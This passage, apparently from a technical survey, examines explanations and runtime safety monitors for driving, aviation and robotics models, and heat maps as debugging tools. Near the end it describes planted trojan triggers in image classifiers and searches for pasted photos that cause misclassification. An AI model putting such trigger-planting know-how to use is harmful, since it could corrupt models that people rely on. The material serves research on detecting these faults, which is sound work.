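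The designers tried several brief reasons and chose the shortest, "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time. The assistant uses a machine-learning model to estimate when each aircraft will land, then calculates the order that keeps total runway use as short as possible. A set of rules turns the result into text. Because the program calculated the displayed time, the explanation can be faithful in a way that a reconstructed reason may not be. But it does not show why the model expects an aircraft to land at that time. If the estimate is wrong, a controller has to notice from experience or open the more detailed levels of explanation.

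The reading times are design targets, not measurements, and early sessions with controllers used only rough prototypes. Venditti and colleagues planned a test with a realistic prototype for the end of 2025. Until someone measures whether controllers make better decisions with the explanations, the design shows only how explanations might fit into their work.

Supervisors have even more time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes experienced controllers who continually test an AI system, look for errors that recur across different parts of the airspace, and decide when colleagues should use it. Engineers then trace the causes of the errors. A supervisor can take the time to gather evidence that the system often fails in storms before deciding that colleagues should stop using it in storms.

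Supervising a fleet looks unhurried as long as few vehicles need help at once. If $n$ vehicles each raise $\lambda$ alerts an hour, and each alert takes $t$ hours to handle, the share of the supervisor's time they take up is

$$\rho = n \lambda t$$

Suppose one person supervises 10 drones that each raise six alerts an hour, so an alert arrives every minute on average. If each alert takes 10 seconds to handle, the supervisor is busy 17% of the time. If reading a detailed explanation raises that to a minute, the supervisor is busy all the time and unanswered alerts pile up. Alerts also tend to arrive together, because one storm can affect every drone in the area. A fleet supervisor therefore has time for explanations only if the drones can hold a safe position, or land, while they wait.

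### Later versions of the guidance

EASA has since begun to turn Issue 02 into rules. In November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's terms of reference, this work is based on Issue 02. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The entries for Levels 3A and 3B therefore remain guidance. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September EASA was still working towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

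Level 3 is the main addition in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. EASA's announcement (2026) describes operations in which the end user is remote or absent, matching the earlier division between Levels 3A and 3B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the proposal also keeps the distinction between operational and development explainability. The draft therefore keeps the basic scheme, but neither account confirms that the explanation requirements for each level are unchanged. In an overview for a September conference, EASA (2026) still asks for explanations that suit the operational context and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

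The draft adds two forms of oversight for Level 3, according to the blog post. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring, so a machine has to respond in time instead of a person.

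## Whether a machine can use an explanation as a safety monitor

A program can reduce a heat map to a number, compare the number with a limit and raise an alarm within milliseconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read the map and may be distracted. This is the best reply to the sceptical argument, because it removes human reading time from the time budget. The map must still be ready in time, and it must provide information about coming failures that is missing from signals that take less computation.

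### A monitor with a fallback

An alarm protects people only if something responds to it. A standard arrangement for this is called Simplex. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) traces it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that performs less well but can be verified, and a switch. The complex controller runs the system while the simple one could still take over safely. The switch hands control to the simple controller when a safe takeover is about to become impossible.

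A car's simplest fallback is to brake. The stopping distance is then the braking distance plus the distance the car travels while the monitor detects the problem and switches to braking. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 11.2 metres. A warning three seconds before the hazard leaves 40 metres, which is more than enough. A one-second warning leaves 13.4 metres, so detection and switching together can take only 0.16 seconds.

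The usual safety switch relies on measurements such as position and speed and needs no explanation. The driving system by Patapati and colleagues similarly uses a small collision predictor that overrides the main model when contact seems imminent. But a switch like this needs the positions of obstacles, and if the same faulty perception feeds both the controller and the switch, both may miss the danger. A saliency map could help by showing that the network is behaving unusually even when the perception system detects no obstacles.

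### How ThirdEye turns a map into an alarm

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor of this kind for a network that steers a car. It works in five steps:

1. For each camera frame, ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies of the frame.
2. It turns the map into a single score. Stocco and colleagues tried three scores: the average over all pixels, the change in the map since the previous frame, and the error an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs the map. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, which it does badly for unfamiliar inputs.
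3. It groups the scores into short windows of time and keeps either the highest or the average score in each window.
4. It compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, ThirdEye fits a statistical distribution to scores from normal driving and finds the level that 95% of them should stay below.
5. If the result is above the threshold, ThirdEye sends a warning to the driving system or the human driver.

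Setting the threshold requires no examples of failures, which is an advantage because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that might go wrong on a road.

Stocco and colleagues ran the test in Udacity's driving simulator. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network steered the car around a track at a constant 30 mph, and leaving the track counted as a failure. In 51 laps, a network trained only on sunny weather drove in rain, snow, fog or darkness. In another 20 laps, the weather was sunny but the network had a deliberate fault, such as wrongly labelled training data. The laps produced 349 failures, about two-thirds of them from the faulty networks.

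The baseline for ThirdEye was SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the steering network. Averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds, the best version of ThirdEye detected 99% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle detected 86%, and 31% of its alarms were correct. ThirdEye's detection rate fell only slightly with longer warning times, from 100% at one second to 98% at three.

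To combine precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of failures detected), Stocco and colleagues use a score that favours recall:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

ThirdEye's reported score is 85 out of 100 and SelfOracle's is 57, a lead of 49%. Part of this lead seems to come from an error in the results table. In the most extreme weather, SelfOracle had a precision of 23% and a recall of 87%. With these values, the scoring formula gives 68, but the table lists 33. With that figure corrected, SelfOracle's overall score would be about 69, and ThirdEye's lead would be just under 25%.

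### False alarms

ThirdEye's threshold allows a false alarm in 5% of normal windows. If each window lasts a second, that means three false alarms a minute, or 180 an hour. A driver might put up with a warning light that came on this often, but a car that braked each time would be unusable and could cause rear-end collisions. If there were one real failure an hour and ThirdEye caught it, only one alarm in 181 would be correct. In the test, 44% of alarms were correct because failures were far more common.

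The test also let a monitor score perfectly without predicting failures, because Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny laps with a healthy network. A monitor that simply recognised snow could sound its alarm throughout a snowy lap without penalty, even if it could not distinguish the seconds before a crash from the rest of the lap. This may be why ThirdEye did equally well one second and three seconds before a failure. Recognising unfamiliar weather is useful, but it does not obviously require a saliency map.

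Stocco and colleagues measured how well ThirdEye raises alarms, but nothing in the simulator acted on those alarms. They did not test whether a fallback triggered by an alarm would have kept the car on the track.

### Asking several networks instead

ThirdEye did much worse in a later comparison, although two of its developers took part. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it against two ways of estimating how uncertain a network is. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times and switches off random units each time. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. In both cases, the monitor measures how much the answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ vary around their average $\mu$:

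$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - \mu)^2$$

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees on a sunny road. Their average is 2.4 degrees and their spread $\sigma$ is 0.5 degrees. In snow, they propose −8, 3, 12, 0 and 6 degrees. The average is almost the same, at 2.6 degrees, but the spread is 6.6 degrees, so a monitor that checked only the average would miss the disagreement between the networks.

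Grewal and colleagues used recordings from the earlier work, and their final set contained 265 failures. The table gives averages over the three kinds of test and the three warning times.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | "105× slower" than ensembles |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 13.6 ms |
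| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 17.7 ms |

An ensemble of five was therefore more accurate than ThirdEye and far faster. The speed difference is unsurprising, because five networks need five forward passes, while SmoothGrad needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes. If "105× slower" refers to the ensemble of five, a ThirdEye map took about 0.26 seconds, which is fast enough for a three-second warning but too slow for the one-second case above. These times come from a CPU, and a GPU would probably shorten them.

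ThirdEye's score fell from 85 to 66 between the two papers, which Grewal and colleagues attribute to how they defined the windows. The earlier experiment used 15 frames for every window, but different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates, so 15 frames did not always cover the same amount of time. Grewal and colleagues calculated the actual frame rate of each recording. This change reversed the ranking of the two older monitors, which makes the original result look fragile.

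The evidence for the ensembles' lead is also limited. Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results, and they tried many more versions of their own methods than of ThirdEye. They counted false alarms only in normal driving, so a monitor that just recognised snow would have done well here too. The ensembles apparently judged recordings of laps that other networks had driven. If so, they detected the faulty networks' failures without access to those networks, which is evidence against the idea that a monitor needs to see inside the network it monitors.

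### Attribution as a measure of risk

The steering network in these tests used one camera. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three newer driving networks, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which use images from six cameras to plan a path for the next few seconds. They tested whether the pattern of a heat map could predict a bad plan.

Their method divides the six images into small regions and searches for those that matter most. A region scores highly if the planner produces nearly the same path from the selected regions alone, and a very different path without them. From the finished map, Yang and colleagues calculate three numbers. The first is entropy,

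$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total score at pixel $i$. Entropy is zero if one pixel has the entire score and highest if all pixels share it equally. The second number measures how widely the scores spread within each camera's image. The third, the Gini coefficient, measures how unequally the cameras share the total. With six cameras, it is 0 if they share it equally and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

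A simple statistical model used the three numbers to predict whether the planned path would hit something. Its AUROC was about 0.77 for all three planners, and 0.76 to 0.78 on unseen scenes. Information about scene layout, such as the number of visible objects, gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of unseen cases with the highest predicted risk, they caught 40 to 42% of the cases with the largest path errors, four times as many as expected by chance. With RISE maps instead of their own, the AUROC for collisions fell to between 0.64 and 0.73.

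This is better evidence than ThirdEye's that maps carry information about danger, because the model had to tell safe plans from unsafe ones across ordinary driving scenes. But each map took between 174 and 1,270 seconds to produce. A car at 30 mph would travel more than two kilometres before even the fastest map was ready. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too slow for real-time monitoring and suggest trying gradient methods.

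Their ten additional control variables include the car's current speed but not the path the planner had just produced. They deliberately excluded the path because it is so closely related to the errors they wanted to predict. That makes sense for finding out whether maps merely reflect the scene. But a monitor in a car always has the planned path, so the practical question is whether a map improves on it.

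### The 2026 audit

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) examined whether a safety monitor can use a network's internal features, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. It covered LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes around the car, and VAD, which plans a path. For each network, the researchers trained one monitor on internal features, another on information available without looking inside the network, and usually a third on both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was the predicted lanes. For VAD, it was the planned path, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the car's own motion.

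| Failure to predict | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m too far left or right after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
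| Planned path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not given |

The figures are AUROCs. Outside information did better than the internal features on five of the six failures and about equally well on the sixth. When the internal features were added to it, Advani and colleagues could not distinguish any improvement from chance. The internal features look impressive on their own, so a team that tested only them could easily have reported a successful monitor.

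The difference between the last two columns measures how much internal access adds. For LaneSegNet it was −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.008. This rules out a large improvement for the kind of monitor trained, though not a tiny one. More information can even make a monitor worse, because it has to learn from limited data, and the internal features increased the number of inputs to VAD's monitor from 24 to 536.

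For VAD, Advani and colleagues also measured how much a monitor would reduce failures. About 31% of the plans failed, meaning they either strayed more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average or hit another road user. When the monitor rejected the fifth of plans it rated riskiest, the failure rate among the rest fell to 20.0% with internal features, 17.1% with outside information and 17.6% with both.

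The test may favour the planned path, since the error is partly defined by that path. Advani and colleagues therefore included the last two rows, where the right answer depends on boundaries and road users that the outside information does not include. The internal features still gave no clear advantage in those rows.

Comparing the internal features with only part of the outside information would have favored the internal features. In predicting the combined failure, path error or collision, they reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's motion and command and 0.815 for the planned path and command. All the outside information together reached 0.900. The choice of comparison matters for other monitors too. *LFA* (2026) combines features from several layers of an object detector to predict its errors, and reports better results than monitors that use a single layer. Those monitors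 also use internal features, so this result does not show that a monitor needs them. *LFA* also notes that the EU AI Act and the standard ISO/PAS 8800 call for runtime monitoring, so carmakers will have to choose between such monitor designs.

The audit covers only two networks and fairly simple monitors, and VAD never drove a car in the experiment, so nobody knows how many crashes any of these monitors would prevent. The audit also provides no direct evidence about attribution maps, because it tested internal features, which describe what a network computed for one image. An attribution map estimates how the output would change if the image were different, so it could help a monitor even where the tested features did not.

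### The same test for maps

An equivalent test for maps would have five steps:

1. Define the failures, including some that the planned path does not reveal by itself, such as touching the road boundary.
2. Train a monitor on everything the car already has, including its speed, its command, the planned path and, if possible, the disagreement within a small ensemble.
3. Train the same kind of monitor on the same frames with the map added.
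4. Compare the two on new scenes and calculate $\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{with map}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{without map}}$, with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat the comparison with maps from a network with random weights. If those maps help just as much, the benefit comes from the image and not from anything the planner has learned.

For real-time use, the monitor should receive only maps that would have been ready by the deadline. If $\Delta$ were clearly above zero, the next experiment would connect the monitor to a fallback in a simulator and count the crashes it prevents and the unnecessary stops it causes.

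Yang and colleagues already have the maps and planned paths, so they could do most of the second, third and fourth steps with a few more regressions. Collisions would be the most interesting case. In the audit, neither internal features nor outside information did much better than 0.70 at predicting that a path would come within a metre of another road user, so a map could still improve the prediction a lot. Yang and colleagues report 0.77 for collisions, which looks promising, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the planners and the definitions of failure differ.

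### Predicting a failure without explaining it

A map can be useful to a monitor even if it is a poor explanation. ThirdEye's simplest score is the average of all the pixels in a map. Scrambling the pixels would leave the average unchanged, so this score contains no information about where the network was looking. The published formula for the second score has the same weakness. If $h_{t,p}$ is the score of pixel $p$ in frame $t$ and there are $n$ pixels, then

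$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \big(h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p}\big) = \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t-1}$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average over frame $t$. If the network stopped relying on the lane markings and relied equally strongly on some trees, the score would be zero. The software may use absolute differences, which would avoid this, since the distribution that ThirdEye fits to its scores accepts only positive numbers.

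The reasons researchers give for their scores also conflict. Stocco and colleagues expect a network's attention to scatter and weaken before a failure, while Yang and colleagues expect trouble when a planner relies too heavily on a few regions. ThirdEye sounds its alarm when the average is high, although the argument for using the average was that it falls during bad driving. The alarm can still work, just as the punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example revealed errors without explaining anything.

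A heat map used as an alarm should be compared with other signals that might predict failures, and in the steering tests a small ensemble predicted them much better. If nobody can explain why an alarm works, it also needs to be retested whenever conditions change, because there is no particular reason to expect its correlation with failures to last.

Faithfulness becomes essential once the response depends on what the map highlights. Suppose a map shows that a planner is relying almost entirely on its left camera, and another program reports dirt on that lens. The car could ignore the left camera and replan instead of stopping in traffic. If the map is wrong, the car might discard its best source of information. ThirdEye and the method by Yang and colleagues do not attempt this, since they reduce each map to one or three numbers.

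### Built-in explanations at run time

Built-in explanations largely solve the problem of delay. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a system that anticipates collisions and draws heat maps from its own attention weights. The maps need only one forward pass and no additional modules, although engineers have to switch off a faster way of computing attention that does not expose the weights. The smaller versions produce maps that centre closely on the expected point of impact, which makes them plausible, but the alert might still depend on something else. When Kim and Canny masked the areas highlighted by their steering network's attention, more than half had no effect on the network's output.

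Patapati and colleagues built a model that states its reason in the same pass as the action, but they tested only how well it drives. Replacing the attention layer with a simpler way of combining the inputs lowered the success rate from 95% to 92%, so the layer helps the car drive, but this does not show that the attention weights explain why the car turned. The whole system also had a lower collision rate than an earlier one (1.0% against 2.6%), but they never tested it without the separate collision predictor, so the predictor's share of the improvement is unknown.

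Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, tie the reason more closely to the action. Their network first chooses among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and then passes its choice to a second part that selects from 21 possible reasons:

$$M(x) = \big(M_a(x),\; M_r(x, M_a(x))\big)$$

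Here $M_a$ selects the action for image $x$, and $M_r$ selects the reason. The reason can therefore depend on the chosen action, which earlier designs did not allow, but the action does not depend on the reason. Once the network is trained, an engineer could delete $M_r$ without changing the car's behavior. In this respect the stated reason resembles a post-hoc explanation, even though the network produces it in the same pass as the action.

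Hosseini Azad and colleagues evaluate the network with the Joint F1 score, which counts a prediction as correct when both the action and the reason match the dataset's labels. They list 33 acceptable pairs, such as stopping for a pedestrian. If the network stopped because of a shadow but output "pedestrian" as its reason in a scene with a pedestrian, the prediction would still count as correct. Editing the image would be a more revealing test. If the network outputs "red light" as its reason for stopping, it should drive on when the light is changed to green and nothing else is in the way.

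Temel's TRACE records each decision of a robot in four layers. The first links every detected object to the sensor readings behind it. The second stores the robot's estimate of the scene, such as whether an aisle is blocked. The third records the chosen action, the alternatives and what would have changed the choice, and the fourth compares the intended action with what the robot did. In one simulated example, a robot stopped because a pedestrian was 1.5 metres away with a collision risk of 0.70. According to the record, it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the distance had been at least 2 metres.

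An engineer can easily test that last statement by changing the distance to 2 metres and running the planner again. If the planner chooses by these recorded quantities, its part of the record can be faithful, which a heat map often is not. The record is weaker on perception, because it shows that a network classified a cluster of laser points as a pedestrian but not why.

Temel tested TRACE on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse. It took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision and linked 98.6% of the decision factors to sensor evidence. That percentage mostly measures whether the logging worked, because the simulation included preset faults, such as a 3% chance of corrupting a link to the evidence. TRACE also scored 98.1% for records that contain the action, the alternatives and the reason, but the paper reports 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make the score 95.4%. Temel estimated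 the figures for LIME, SHAP and attention from what those methods can do in principle, without running them. He also did not test whether the records help investigators or make robots safer.

A monitor could also use a decision record while the system is running. In Tempe, a rule that slowed the car whenever the software kept relabeling an object ahead might have prevented the collision or reduced its force. Such a rule would need only the labels the software already produced, but engineers would first have to measure how often it slowed the car unnecessarily.

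## Heat maps as an offline debugging tool

An engineer debugging recorded failures has no deadline and can use even very slow heat maps. The maps that Yang and colleagues used in 2026 to predict bad driving plans took at least 174 seconds each, too long for use in a moving car. At that speed, ten GPUs could map almost 10,000 scenes over a weekend.

Comparing many maps also helps. One map that highlights a patch of road could be a fluke, but 200 that highlight the same kind of patch suggest a pattern. The engineer can test this suspicion by changing the image and running the model again, then retrain the model if the suspicion proves right. A wrong map may waste only an afternoon of the engineer's time, provided somebody tests what it suggests.

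### The tag on the horse pictures

In a well-known success, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patches of an image statistically. Both recognised horses very accurately in the test pictures.

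The LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where some pictures had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. The test pictures came from the same collection, so a classifier that relied on the tag could still score well.

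Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images to test what the maps suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The maps had drawn attention to the tag, and the edits established that it affected the Fisher vector classifier's answer.

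Looking through maps one by one takes a lot of time, so they also built a tool called SpRAy that groups similar maps by spectral clustering. In the simplest form of this technique, $W_{ij}$ is the similarity between maps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

then indicate how many groups there are. Take four maps, two of which highlight a corner and two the centre. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large gap after the second one indicates two groups.

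SpRAy sorted the horse maps into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a clue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

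These are individual discoveries, so they do not show how many other faults the maps missed.

### Editing an agent that plays CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used attribution to edit an agent that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws and collect a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

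The agent's network chooses actions and also estimates its chance of completing the level. Hilton and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to attribute this estimate to activity in a hidden layer across a few thousand frames, then reduced the layer's 32 channels to a handful of recurring features. Some of these clearly corresponded to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

This helped them trace individual errors. In one frame, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own character for a buzzsaw. The agent also failed one level after an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, because its network had no memory of earlier frames.

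To test whether they had identified the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues removed them one at a time. If $v$ is the direction in the hidden layer that represents buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

Since $Pv = 0$, the next layer no longer receives anything along $v$, while patterns perpendicular to $v$ pass through unchanged. Each version was run on 10,000 levels, and the causes of the failures were recorded.

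| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit buzzsaws 34 times as often, with no increase in other failures. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map. But the edit had only 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised failures caused by right-moving enemies from 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can change direction. Hilton and colleagues nevertheless report no measurable side effects from either edit.

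The attributions were sometimes hard to read. A single buzzsaw sometimes received positive and negative scores in neighbouring positions. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this happens when features usually appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% at the end of a level, where there is both a coin and a long wall. The network could get the same result by adding 1% for each, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. The attributions were also strange in unusual frames, including the one with the imaginary buzzsaw, and these are often the frames an engineer most needs to understand.

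The method also worked poorly on agents that had not learned well. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99% of new levels, and the researchers rated 70 to 96% of their features as interpretable. Agents trained on 300 levels completed about two-thirds of new levels, and the researchers rated only 6 to 23% of their features as interpretable. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest that an engineer may struggle most with the models that most need debugging.

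Even a correct attribution to the coin doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level, because the coin is always at the end. When researchers later moved the coin in a slightly different version of the game, the agent was better described as heading for the end of the level.

### Planted bugs

Researchers need known faults to measure how often heat maps reveal them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and computed the maps. In a separate experiment, they asked 54 people to judge whether models were fit to sell.

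| Planted bug | What happened to the maps | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| All birds had a sky background and all dogs a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background | Were unsure about the model |
| 10% of training labels were wrong | They looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Some trained weights had been replaced with random ones | Guided backpropagation and several related maps hardly changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
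| The inputs were unlike the training data | Some looked much the same as maps from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The maps did best on the background bug. The network had clearly learned the shortcut, because it was right 97% of the time when given only the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with two answer keys, using the structural similarity index (SSIM) described earlier. All the methods scored well against the more lenient key, from 0.78 to 0.98, but this key was partly based on an attribution map of the background.

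The stricter key marked the whole background as important and the animal as unimportant. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. One of these, VarGrad, had the highest score under the lenient key. Adebayo and colleagues say the two keys give similar evidence, which is true of most methods but not of these two.

Most people noticed that the maps of the model with the background bug highlighted unexpected regions, yet some still recommended it. On a scale from 1 (definitely not ready to sell) to 5 (definitely ready), their median ratings for this model were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the type of map. For a healthy model they were 4, 4 and 3. The study compared three types of map but had no group without maps, so it doesn't show how much the maps contributed to the ratings.

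A program might have been better than a person at detecting the last bug in the table. Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient maps for pictures of clothing with both a clothing classifier and a digit classifier. The two sets of maps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

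### Bugs nobody has thought of

In the background experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know this. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but, unknown to her, relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

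Some networks were trained to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the tag, for example, if adding the tag to an image changed the network's answer to the tag's associated class more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

They first tested the easier case, in which the user suspects the tag and computes heat maps for images that contain it. The table shows how similar these maps were to an ideal map that marks only the tag.

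| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, healthy network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, healthy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. With dog breeds, the gradient maps of the healthy network were closer to the ideal than those of the faulty one. An engineer who found the tag highlighted might therefore spend weeks trying to fix a fault that did not exist. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

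In the harder case, the engineer has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and healthy networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their bone-age figures support this less clearly. Except for guided backpropagation, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they classify as weak, so the maps did differ. But the maps of two healthy networks might differ just as much, and an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make the comparison. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper, argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious features.

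Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, again on a scale from 1 to 5. They had warned some of the participants about possible spurious features. Without a warning, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 for people who saw no explanation and 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, SmoothGrad users still gave a median of 3. Only people using TCAV, which tests whether a model responds to a concept that the user supplies, clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

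The horse tag is consistent with these results. Nobody knew about it, but it was visible and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. An engineer who looks at maps of ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of including at least one with a tag. If a feature appears in one picture out of 3,000, the chance of finding it among 100 random pictures is 3%.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted rare bugs called trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, they altered one training image in 3,000 so that any picture with a smiley-face sticker would be labelled a bullfrog. They then tested whether 16 attribution methods could locate the trigger, and made the task easier by using only images that contained it. Only occlusion consistently did better than a simple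 edge detector.

This test penalizes precise maps because Casper and colleagues correlated each map with the whole area of the sticker, which covered about 8% of the image. A map that marked exactly a quarter of the sticker and nothing else would get a correlation of only 0.48, even if the network used nothing outside that quarter. Occlusion hides whole blocks at a time, so its maps fill the area better. Still, an engineer who knows nothing about the sticker needs a map that clearly stands out, and few of the methods produced one.

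Casper and colleagues also tried nine methods that need no examples of the trigger and instead create new images to make the network give a chosen answer. In surveys of 1,000 people, each participant tried to identify the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods raised the success rate considerably, but none helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Real bugs may be harder to find, since networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

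Because cars can fail to detect pedestrians, Casper and colleagues ran one experiment in which they searched for small photographs that could be pasted onto pictures of clothing to make a classifier label them as traffic-related objects, such as street signs. Only one of 1,000 photographs worked on at least half of the clothing pictures in its test, but 87 of the 100 searches found a photograph that worked on at least one picture, so rare failures of this kind seem easy to find. The experiment used an ordinary image classifier, and none of these controlled tests used a driving detector.

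### Debugging a pedestrian detector

An engineer can debug a driving detector by combining the grouping used by Lapuschkin and colleagues with controlled changes to the images. Suppose the detector misses 600 of the 20,000 labelled pedestrians in a set of recordings. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the computing time.

The engineer sets aside recordings from several other towns for the final test. She then collects the 600 missed pedestrians and 600 that the detector found at similar distances and in similar light. She needs the successes for comparison because the detector might miss people when a helpful clue is absent, and heat maps are bad at highlighting absent features. For unlabeled recordings, she could start with the scenes that a method like Yang and colleagues' rates riskiest.

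When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to explain, so the engineer maps the detector's score for "pedestrian" at the place where the box should have been. D-RISE apparently needed 171 seconds per frame with one detector. At that rate, 1,200 maps would take 57 hours on one GPU, or one night on eight. She also computes a second type of map, since two methods may suggest different causes.

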